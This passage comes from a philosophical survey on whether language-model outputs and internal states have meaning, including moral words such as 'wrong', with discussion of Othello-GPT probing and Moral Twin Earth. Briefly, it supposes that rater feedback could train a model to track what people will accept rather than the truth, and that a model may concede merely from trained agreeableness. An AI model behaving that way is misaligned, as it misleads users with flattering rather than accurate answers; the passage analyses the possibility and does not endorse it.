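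Stone and Stojnić reply with a human version of the game. A friend gives the same description of Marion Starlight but has misremembered the history and is thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre, so the friend's intention does not give the name its reference. This is less clear than cases where a name already has a history. Luke's only belief about Peano fits Gödel, and we still say he is wrong about Peano. Someone might similarly say the friend is wrong about Barras. The example weakens the inference from a new name to an intention, but it does not establish what else gives the name its reference.

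### Using conventions that other people started

Even if people needed intentions to create a language, each later use of it may not need one. Grindrod (2024) makes this point in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* and argues that, to understand the meaning of a model's output, philosophers should ask what it takes to use an existing word. They have instead been asking whether the model's internal states meet the conditions for a thought to have content. Grindrod applies two theories of what using an existing word requires.

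The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who doubted Kripke's account of how names keep their reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, which it now refers to even though he intended no change. Evans explained names through naming practices, bodies of information that a community associates with a person or thing. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the person or thing directly, while consumers only use what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to refer to Aristotle.

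Grindrod thinks that models are consumers of every name they use. They store information associated with each name, as their flexible answers to questions show, but they never meet the people and things named. This seems a fair description of how a text-only model depends on human speakers. But Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops that condition, partly because later text could settle which practice a name belongs to. So the theory that counts models as users of names is a revised version of Evans's.

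The second theory needs less revision. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by what the word has done for people. A word survives because both speakers and hearers benefit when hearers respond to it in a certain way, and this benefit is its function. Each use of a word inherits its function from earlier uses, whether or not a mental state accompanies it, just as a heart that fails to pump is still for pumping.

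Grindrod argues that a word's function helps explain why a model produces it, because training makes the model sensitive to where people have used the word, and those uses reflect its function. The function does not help explain the ants' trail. Grindrod accepts that the explanation for a model, unlike the one for a human speaker, depends on a statistical analysis of other people's usage. But Millikan's theory also has the advantage of specifying which causal links matter. For example, a lamp post may cause a dent in a car door, but the dent does not exist because dents have been useful for telling people about lamp posts.

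Baggio and Murphy doubt that histories can explain the meaning of most words. The history of "Peano" leads back to Peano, but they ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" could lead back to, and suggest that such words are anchored in concepts. "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a model has no obvious location. They also think that people refer by using words, and that it is a mistake to say the words themselves refer. In their view, Luke's message differs from the ants' trail because we suspect he meant something by it.

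Their argument about "democracy" matters for the diary reply, because "wrong" is more like "democracy" than like "Peano". It is a good objection to any view that a word's meaning is always a thing at the end of a chain, but it is weaker against Millikan, since a word can have a function without naming anything. On words like "here", Stone and Stojnić note that we easily understand "you" in a bank's automatic letter, though its designers had never met the customer. "Your" in the diary reply is just as easy. "Here" is harder, and Grindrod also says that words whose reference depends on context need much more work.

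Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails and became as fluent as one that learned from Wikipedia. They take this as a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, but Mandelkern and Linzen seem able to explain it by saying that fluent output means nothing when the training strings have no history of use. Baggio and Murphy finally suggest that a chatbot's text about electrons is about electrons in the sense that it has the same subject matter as a person's text would, although it doesn't refer to them. That would be enough to let us check its claims, which was their reason for caring about the question.

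### Selecting a word

Stone and Stojnić think that Kripke misdescribed his example of the pet aardvark named Napoleon. In their view, the owner has coined a new name that sounds the same as the emperor's, rather than changing what the emperor's name stands for. The two names are separate words, like "racket" for a loud noise and "racket" for tennis. This explains why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about the emperor in one half and the aardvark in the other. If they are right, we need to explain what determines which of the two names someone has used, and that person's intention is only one possible explanation.

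They turn to their account of slips for a better one. On that account, a speaker uses whichever word the speaker selects. The speaker first forms a message that includes, say, the concept of a dog. The concept activates the entry for "dog" in the speaker's mental lexicon, or store of words, and activation spreads to related entries such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". Only the most active entry controls the later stages, which work out the grammar, the sounds and finally the movements of the mouth.

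Slips can also arise in those later stages. Even when the right entries are selected, their sounds can get mixed up, so that "big feet" comes out as "fig beet". The speaker does not supervise these automatic processes. Stone and Stojnić conclude that an intention to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it.

An entry's history determines which word it belongs to. The tennis word "racket" goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the noise word began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Two people use the same word if their entries trace back to the same coining. A listener who knows only the tennis word and hears "cut the racket" has to work out that this is a different word, and then adds a new entry.

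Stone and Stojnić argue that something similar happens in a language model. The model computes different vectors for the two kinds of "racket". These vectors help determine the output, as a speaker's entries do, and they trace back through the training text to the same two coinings. So the model's output consists of English words, and an English word has its standing meaning whenever someone or something produces it in the right way.

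The slips alone do not establish this, because a person who says "rats" instead of "cats" still intends to speak English and to say something about animals. The slip shows that a word can mean something its speaker did not intend, but we might still think it has meaning only because the speaker had other intentions. Stone and Stojnić address this gap by comparing a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs are moves in chess because its design makes it act in accordance with the rules, even though it does not intentionally follow them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that the same string could belong to many languages, so we need to know which rules apply. The account of words already answers this objection, because the strings descend from English words and so the rules of English apply. The argument therefore needs both the chess comparison and the causal history.

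The account also implies that the meaning of some outputs is indeterminate. If a model opens a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", it may not have selected either the word for the animal or the word for the club, and then nothing makes "bat" mean one or the other. Green accepts this sort of result for the name "Aristotle", which might be the philosopher's or the shipping magnate's. Usually the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. When it does not, there may be no fact of the matter, as sometimes happens with people. Most outputs, including the diary reply, are not indeterminate in this way.

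### The doctor who points at the wrong room

Stone and Stojnić give another argument for separating meaning from intention. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. The doctor thinks that Mary is in Room 9 and that it is four o'clock, so the doctor points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago, so it is five, and Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven.

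Suppose a doctor tells a nurse to give Jane the medication at seven, but means that Mary should have it at six. The nurse who does as told can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. If a sentence had meaning only when it matched the speaker's intention, the doctor would have said nothing, and the nurse would have been acting on an illusion. Stone and Stojnić think neither of them would be happy with that conclusion. In a second example, the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a text message meant for the doctor's child, about a test at four o'clock. The message still means that the nurse should not forget a test.

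These examples suggest the opposite of Sita's bat, where most people are supposed to side with the speaker's intention over everyone else's interpretation. Grindrod describes a pluralist proposal that could accommodate both. When the speaker's intention and the public evidence diverge, an utterance may have more than one content, one fixed by what the speaker had in mind and another by what the audience could observe. A chatbot's sentence could then have public content even if it lacked the private kind. In the doctor's case, the pluralist view seems closer to what we think than the view that only one content is real.

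### Why meaning is "a low bar"

Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" because so many kinds of system can produce it. They imagine three ways of producing the same conversation with Guinzburg. In the first, people or a very fast demon secretly write the replies, with the usual intentions. In the second, a simple program retrieves human-written passages and stitches them together with mechanical paraphrases. In the third, the real ChatGPT produces the replies. On their account, the sentences mean the same thing in all three cases, and Guinzburg could complain about the same falsehoods.

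The stitching program meets the account's requirements even though it has nothing much like a human lexicon and forms no message before it selects its words. Stone and Stojnić count its output as English because the passages, and the words it uses for paraphrasing, have the right histories. In this case, history seems to matter more than selection, which brings their view closer to Lederman and Mahowald's than they suggest. Stone and Stojnić would still deny that a chatbot's words have a second-class, derivative meaning.

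They leave open whether a chatbot itself means what it says, and their account does not require the system to have a mind or understand the user. If the account is right, "It was wrong to read your partner's diary" has its ordinary meaning when a chatbot outputs it, and another chatbot that tells the user it was fine contradicts the first. But the stitching program could also produce both sentences, and nobody would conclude that it had a view on whether reading the diary was wrong.

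Evaluative words may need more than this. When ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning", Stone and Stojnić objected partly because it had not read the essay. But a speaker who calls something stunning also normally expresses a judgment of taste, and they doubt that ChatGPT can make genuine aesthetic judgments. They therefore refuse to endorse such sentences as true when ChatGPT outputs them, and say that an honest system should avoid them. If "wrong" works like "stunning", the diary reply could have its ordinary meaning and still be something that a chatbot without moral judgments should not output.

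## How a model's words could get meaning from its own internal states

A sentence may have its ordinary meaning but mean nothing to whoever or whatever produced it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws every sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result. But the copier doesn't condemn anyone by copying an inscription that condemns a tomb robber, because they don't know what it says.

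The precondition argument requires more than this of anyone who judges that it was wrong to read the diary. A language model whose words had only borrowed meaning would be in the same position as the copier. We therefore need to know whether the vectors inside a model are about anything, regardless of how people interpret its output. Two thought experiments suggest that they are not.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

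In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters that are excellent answers, but still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that following formal rules for symbols, which is all a computer program does, cannot produce understanding.

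The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, so the person's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person's head would then contain a second system, which might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

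Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, attacks a different part of the rulebook argument, its premise that syntax (rules about how symbols combine) is never enough for semantics. Søgaard calls this an empirical claim that may be true or false. This reply seems more useful here, because the question is whether a network's states have content, not yet whether anyone understands. Training might produce states with content, and the rulebook story gives us no way to find out whether it does.

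The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published their octopus test in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when someone asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that chatbots often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the islanders may never notice the switch, yet we are still inclined to say that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own.

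Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, but deny that its word for coconuts would therefore be meaningless. People had a concept of water before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, even though nobody could then have identified it by its composition. They argue that the octopus likewise has part of a concept. This is a good reply if relations between concepts can supply meaning, which Bender and Koller doubt.

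### The vector grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for language models, whose vectors seem to lead only to other vectors. They call it the vector grounding problem. Researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate with the word "dog":

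- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

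Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. An image of a dog also needs something to make it about dogs. For the same reason, they doubt that adding a camera or a robot body is enough. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, links vectors for pictures to vectors for words, and both kinds of vector still need grounding. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may be just their role in inference.

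They take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of mental representation:

1. The state carries information about something, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The state has the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.

The second condition makes error possible. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke wasn't selected for indicating fire. But evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so they misrepresent when they respond and no edge is there, as happens in some optical illusions.

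Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who interact with the world wrote the training text. Most of us know about enriched uranium only through other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model for predicting text rather than for representing the world accurately.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the later training. If raters always prefer the more truthful of two replies, the facts determine which reply wins. Internal states that help the model get those facts right survive because they carry information about them, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make many mistakes. On this account, a false answer may even be a sign of content, because a state can fail to track something only if it is supposed to track it.

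The example assumes that the raters know the truth. Real raters can only reward what seems true to them, so training might instead select states that track what they will accept. Such states would still be about something in the world, but it would be people's reactions rather than what we had assumed. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. In the case of the diary reply, a state that looks like a representation of wrongness might have the function of tracking what raters dislike.

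Their account also makes content depend on a network's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an untrained network's states would represent nothing even if its random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a trained chatbot, although further training could soon change that.

Søgaard thinks a similar case refutes the view that only chatbots refer. In it, a base model is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. The view would imply that the chatbot refers and the base model does not, even though the two are identical. As people download and copy the two files, the same difference would hold between thousands of indistinguishable copies.

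Identical things can differ because of their histories, as a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery. But we also want the content of a judgment to help explain what the judge says and does, and two identical networks will do the same things in the same circumstances. If one chatbot's representation of the facts explains its verdict on the diary, it would be odd to deny that the same explanation applies to its twin.

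### Conceptual roles and the word "and"

Piantadosi and Hill start from the relations between concepts. Something is a postage stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. Most people would describe a stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house, or exist only online. So the concept depends on its links to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these links the concept's conceptual role.

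Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn much of this role from text, since people's concepts shaped it. They add that to tell what a model means, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, rather than rely on its training data or objective alone.

This view works best for logical words. Two rules describe how people reason with "and":

- Introduction: from A and B taken separately, infer "A and B".
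- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

Someone who knows that the partner was away and that the diary was locked can infer "The partner was away and the diary was locked". Someone who accepts that sentence can infer either half of it. According to many conceptual-role theorists, to mean "and" by a word is simply to be disposed to make these inferences with it. If a model has the same disposition, it seems to mean "and" too.

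Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to grant that this is the right theory of "and" for people, and that models conform to the rules. They still deny that a model's "and" means anything. Their example is an AND-gate, an electrical circuit whose output is high only if both inputs are high. If "high" stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". But the voltages could just as well stand for bright and dim, or for nothing. We can even read the same circuit as computing "or", by letting "high" stand for "false":

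| First input | Second input | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| high | low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| low | high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| low | low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |

Nothing in the circuit supports one reading over another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that already have content that can be true or false, and they hold that a model's sentences have no such content.

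But the same argument applies to neurons. A neuron that fires only when two others fire could be computing "and" or "or", depending on what firing stands for. If structure alone cannot fix the meaning of a circuit's states, it cannot fix the meaning of a brain's states either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of people goes beyond logical structure. They say that Sita's implicit beliefs contain units that correspond to the things they represent, and that the units' properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. But a model's states might correlate with things in the same way. The gate is therefore a good objection to the theory that structure alone determines meaning, but it does not show a difference between models and people. To show one, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their separate claim that a model's vectors carry no information about the world.

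The gate is also a very small structure, and larger ones are harder to reinterpret without contrivance. Søgaard cites experiments in which researchers extracted usable translations without a dictionary by matching the word vectors of two languages, using only the similar shapes of the two sets. This works because "dog" is related to other English words roughly as "Hund" is to other German ones. If the relations between words were as uninformative as the wiring of a single gate, the method would fail. But it connects vectors only to other vectors, so Søgaard claims only "weak" referential semantics, which is a relation to some representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors.

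Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

### Which combinations philosophers have defended

Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how text relates to the world. A further question is whether reference comes from a model's internal structure or from external causes such as its training text. Søgaard counts sixteen possible combinations of answers but finds that researchers have argued for only five.

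| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, from internal structure | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, from external history | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

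Some of these labels are rough. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can produce reference in limited domains. Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first position would accept the second if pressed, because models draw many correct inferences they could not have memorised.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which both base models and chatbots refer, and both internal structure and external history contribute to what their words mean. Søgaard finds the purely external view too permissive. A network that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same links to its training text as a fluent one, so on that view it would understand just as much. This is a fair objection to an account of understanding, but a weaker one to an account of what words mean in a public language, since Stone and Stojnić expected that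 kind of meaning to require little. Structure alone also has trouble explaining what names refer to, since many people could fit what a model has stored about "Peano". The mixed view handles both problems, and it allows that colour words might get their meaning mostly from structure and names mostly from history.

### Experiments on what internal states track

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' representations, and not by thought experiments alone. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. The network received lists of moves but no board and no rules. The experiments had three steps:

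1. Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. In one version the options were "mine", "yours" and "empty".
2. They altered the vectors so that a disc the network had represented as "yours" became "mine".
3. They checked whether the network now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

It did, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as evidence that the internal board causes the predictions rather than merely accompanying them. The paper also describes a 2025 follow-up in which Yuan and Søgaard found very similar internal boards in larger, newer models of differing designs.

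Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT to argue that pretraining can give a model's internal states a function. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so tracking the board is more efficient than memorising sequences. Training therefore favours states that carry information about the board.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that next-token prediction can only produce statistics about strings. But a list of moves determines the position, and a number puzzle with the same rules could produce the same lists, so the result alone is not enough to answer the AND-gate objection. Only the history of the training data could make the network's states be about Othello rather than the puzzle.

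Success at prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate internal model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites a network that was trained on routes through a city and predicted them almost perfectly, although its internal map was incoherent. Other networks predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's mechanics.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies how language models track the contents of boxes as a text describes changes to them. Suppose a text says that a diary was put in a red box and then moved to a blue one, and ends with a question about what the blue box contains. A model could update a record after every sentence, or it could gather the relevant information only when it reaches the question. The researchers used causal patching, which swaps internal states between texts,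 as Scott and colleagues did with "bank". They found that the models tended to work out the answer when they reached the question. They suggest this may be because pretraining does not encourage a model to learn information it doesn't need for the task at hand.

This is evidence against a model keeping a complete, running picture of the situation, but not against its states having content. People also often work out where something must be only when asked. A chatbot might similarly represent who read whose diary only while producing its reply.

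In the Othello and box experiments, researchers could compare a model's internal states with a known answer, because the moves or sentences determined where everything was. To test whether a state represents wrongness in the same way, they would first need to know what "wrong" is supposed to track.

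## What fixes the meaning of moral words such as "wrong"

The word "Madrid" in a chatbot's reply has a history of use that leads back to the city. Some philosophers think that "wrong" gets its meaning in much the same way as "Madrid" or "water", even though wrongness is not a physical object. If they are right, a language model's moral sentences could get their meaning from its training text, just as its sentences about Spain do.

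### The uses of "wrong" and "ought"

A wrong number is an incorrect one, and the wrong way to open a jar is one that doesn't work well. "It was wrong to read your partner's diary" normally means that the act was immoral. But a friend who adds that the partner sets traps for snoopers may mean only that it was unwise.

"Ought" is just as flexible. In "The train ought to be here by now," it expresses an expectation, not an obligation. "You ought to use a hairpin" may be sound advice about a locked diary, even from someone who thinks nobody ought to open it. Chrisman (2012), in *On the Meaning of 'Ought'*, explains that some linguists treat the word as expressing a weak kind of necessity. On this view, an "ought" sentence means that something is so in every possible situation within a restricted set. For the train, these might be the situations in which things run as expected. For the hairpin,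 they might be those in which the diary opens most easily, and for a moral "ought", those that are morally best.

A model can probably separate these uses by the surrounding text, as it does with "lamb" and "bank". But separating them doesn't explain what the moral use is about. The linguists' formula doesn't explain it either, since it presupposes that some situations are morally better than others.

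### Whether "wrong" works like "water"

Naturalists hold that moral properties are part of the natural world that science investigates. Some early naturalists tried to define moral words in non-moral terms. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that every such definition leaves a question open. Someone can grant that reading the diary caused suffering and still sensibly ask whether it was wrong. If "wrong" meant "causes suffering", the question would be silly.

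Later naturalists used an idea from the philosophy of science to avoid this problem. Water is H₂O, although "water" doesn't mean "H₂O" and nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Its inhabitants use the word "water" almost exactly as we do. Yet most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because those are the substances the two communities have been responding to.

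In 1988 the philosopher Richard Boyd applied this idea to moral words. Roughly, on his account, quoted in Horgan and Timmons's *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word true of that property. Such mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases and deference to people who know more. Boyd says that when these are in place, the property regulates the use of the word. According to Hambly and Yeo's *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, he proposes that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. He thinks people's idea of the good has changed as they have learned more about those needs, which is what we should expect if the cluster regulates the word.

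This theory would make it easy for a language model's moral words to have meaning. On this theory, some property regulated how the people who wrote the training text used "wrong", and the word could still refer to that property in the model's output. The model's reply about the diary would then be true if reading the diary had that property, whether or not the model cared about anything.

### Moral Twin Earth

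In 1991 Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's story to argue against Boyd. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives a clear version. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "wrong" to evaluate actions and institutions, normally act on these evaluations, and give them special weight in deciding what to do. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates "good" is maximising overall happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is passing Kant's test, which an action passes if one could will that everyone act the same way. An Earthling says killing an innocent person to save many lives is good, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't.

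On Boyd's theory, the two seem to be talking about different properties, so both could be right. Horgan and Timmons think the two plainly disagree. In their 1996 version, humans and Martians would each arrive at a different moral theory after ideal reflection. If the two groups lived and traded together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call a theory that rules this out "chauvinistic", because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of the words.

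Horgan and Timmons also discuss a disagreement between two colleagues, Putnam and Robert Nozick, about whether governments may spend money on welfare. Both had thought hard about it, and more reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different moral theories fit the two men's considered judgments, on Boyd's view even they may have meant different things by "wrong".

The philosopher Janice Dowell doubts that ordinary speakers can reliably tell whether they disagree with speakers of an imaginary language. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids this problem with a story in which nobody disagrees. You wake up in a hospital after a spaceship crash. An alien nurse tells you that you come from either C-Earth, where overall happiness regulates the use of moral words, or D-Earth, where treating people as ends in themselves does. She asks whether it would be wrong to push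 a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and you say yes. Then she learns that you come from C-Earth, so the crash has probably scrambled your moral judgment.

Would you conclude that it is right to push the man? Sinhababu expects you to say no. Names behave differently. Suppose you had picked out a short person in a photograph as your friend Ben, and then learned that your use of the name came from a tall person. You would accept that Ben is tall. "Madrid" works like "Ben": someone who remembered Madrid as a port would give that up on learning that the name came from an inland city. (If you are a utilitarian and are happy to side with C-Earth, Sinhababu offers K-Earth, where "right" tracks the killing of strangers.)

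Hambly and Yeo reach a related conclusion by writing out how Boyd's theory would let us derive a moral claim:

1. "x is right" attributes whatever property regulates our use of "right" in the appropriate way.
2. Some descriptive property d, such as maximising the satisfaction of desires, regulates it in that way.
3. So "x is right" attributes d.
4. So "x is right" is true if and only if x has d.
5. So x is right if and only if x has d.

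They argue that nobody could come to know the last line this way. Before we accept that a property makes acts right, we tend to check whether it matters morally, for example by considering cases, and the argument includes no such check. This doesn't show that Boyd's theory is false, since an argument can have true premises without being a way to learn its conclusion. Sinhababu's cases are a bigger threat, because we do let facts about regulation settle what "water" and "Ben" refer to, and a defender of the causal theory needs to explain why we don't do the same with "right".

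### What naturalists reply

On Boyd's theory, a property regulates a word in the right way only if people are, to some extent, learning about the property and saying true things about it. Väyrynen thinks critics have overlooked this condition. So if both communities' views would converge after further unbiased reasoning, the same property probably regulates both uses of the word, and the communities disagree about what that property is like. If their views would never converge, at most one community is on the way to the truth about goodness. The other must have started with worse beliefs, or reason less reliably, or use the word for something else. Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer obvious that the two communities are talking about the same thing.

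Golub, in *Normative reference as a normative question*, objects by describing a community whose moral code is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members use "wrong" to guide and criticise each other just as we do, but their verdicts are so different from ours that the two groups can hardly be tracking the same property. Golub has a strong intuition that we still disagree with them about what is wrong. Others will say that the community is talking about something else, and Golub admits having little to say that would change their minds.

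Another reply keeps only part of the comparison with water. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord points out that we defer to scientists about what water is but not about what is right, where we revise our views by doing moral theory. So he proposes that a moral word refers to whichever kind of thing both regulates its use and counts as significant according to the best moral theory. Two communities that agree about most particular cases may then refer to the same thing, even if one of them has the wrong theory.

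This seems an improvement, but Boyd wanted linguists from another planet, with no moral commitments of their own, to be able to work out what "good" refers to, and on Sayre-McCord's view they could not. Researchers who want to check whether an internal state of a model represents wrongness would likewise need some moral theory before they could interpret their measurements.

David Brink holds that anyone who uses "right" intends to pick out the properties that make actions justifiable to other people. Moral theory then determines which properties those are. This can explain how we disagree with the honour community, whose members may share the intention but be badly mistaken. Golub objects that Brink's view explains why two communities share the concept "right" by assuming that they share the concept "justifiable". The view also raises a difficulty for language models, because if moral words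 require this intention, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise could be true of "wrong" even if it is false of "Madrid".

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, accept for the sake of argument that the two communities mean different things, but deny that this matters, because people can disagree while saying things that are both true. Suppose a match will begin when it next rains. One person sees storm clouds in the east and says, "The match will begin soon." The other replies, "The wind is blowing from the west." The sentences are compatible, but the second person disagrees with the first. In the same way, an Earthling who says "Giving to charity is obligatory" also believes that there are especially weighty reasons to give. A twin who says that it isn't obligatory denies this, so their beliefs conflict even if their sentences are compatible.

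### Two models trained on two communities' texts

The following example is invented, and none of these philosophers discusses it. In one community, people call an act wrong if it makes people worse off overall. In another, they call it wrong if it breaches someone's trust. Both communities feel guilt about what they call "wrong", blame each other for it and usually avoid it. They agree about most cases but not all:

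| Act | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a friend who gave you a key | Wrong | Wrong |
| Secretly reading a diary, and so getting its writer urgent medical help | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Reading a diary with permission, which leaves everyone miserable | Wrong | Not wrong |

Engineers train two models, one on each community's texts. A user tells both models about reading a partner's diary, finding signs of an illness and getting the partner treated in time. The first model replies, "It was not wrong to read your partner's diary," and the second replies, "It was wrong to read your partner's diary."

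As Horgan and Timmons understand Boyd's theory, each model's "wrong" refers to a different property, and both replies are true. A user who thinks the models contradict each other has therefore misunderstood at least one of them.

On Väyrynen's reading, the answer depends on whether the two communities would converge if they kept reasoning well, and the texts written so far may not show whether they would. Letting the models argue with each other would not settle it either, because a model could change its position after finding the better view or because its training had made it agreeable.

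On Sayre-McCord's theory, the replies probably contradict each other. The communities agree about the robbery and many similar cases, so a single morally significant kind may well regulate both uses of "wrong". We would use moral theory to work out which reply is false. Brink's theory gives the same result if a model can rely on its community's intention to pick out what is justifiable to others. If the model must have that intention itself and doesn't, its "wrong" has no moral reference.

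Elliott and Isserow's reply works less well for models than for people. On their account, members of the two communities disagree even if their words differ in meaning, because their beliefs about reasons conflict. But if the models have no beliefs, they can't disagree in this way. The second model's answer looks like a denial of the first's, yet both could be true.

Real language models train on texts from many communities, including texts by people like Putnam and people like Nozick. Horgan and Timmons take Boyd to hold that exactly one property regulates each moral word for all humans. If that is false, the word "wrong", as a model learns it from these texts, may not refer to any one property. Väyrynen mentions that Boyd allowed "good" to refer partly to each of two things in some cases. If "wrong" works the same way, it might often be indeterminate whether the diary reply is true.

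### The role of "ought" in deciding what to do

The Moral Twin Earth story is convincing largely because people on both planets use "wrong" to decide what to do and to criticise each other. This suggests that the word gets its meaning from its practical role. Ralph Wedgwood develops such a view in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). Roughly, to accept that you ought to do something is to be committed to making it part of your plan. Wedgwood thinks that this role also fixes what "ought" refers to, which he takes to be a real feature of the world. Schroeder, reviewing the book, notes its "unabashed Platonism". Other philosophers combine the appeal to practical role with expressivism and say that moral words don't primarily represent anything.

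The rule for "ought" leads to a plan, rather than to another sentence as the rules for "and" do. Chrisman's *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* sketches a similar role for "wrong". Believing that an act causes unnecessary suffering tends to lead to the belief that it is wrong, and this leads to an intention not to do it and a preference that others not do it either.

Chrisman distinguishes two ways to understand the link between moral thought and action. On a causal interpretation, thinking that you ought to do something tends to make you do it. On a normative interpretation, that thought commits you to doing it, whether or not you feel inclined to. On this second interpretation, someone who believes that reading other people's diaries is wrong, and reads them anyway without a qualm, has failed to live up to a commitment but may still fully understand the word "wrong".

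On a view of this kind, "wrong" means the same thing in the two communities because it plays the same part in their lives, so they disagree about the diary. The same reasoning applies to the honour community, which is a difficult case for causal theories.

One objection is that the practical role of moral words doesn't fully determine their meaning. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that "obligatory" actions help with losing fat. We would probably take them to be talking about fitness, but they don't use these words as we use moral words. If they felt guilty about missing the gym and shunned others who missed it, we might well decide that they had a very strange morality. A more serious difficulty is deciding which of a moral word's links to feelings and behaviour are part of its meaning. For example, calling someone's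 behaviour wrong also tends to cause awkwardness at social gatherings, but this is presumably not part of what "wrong" means.

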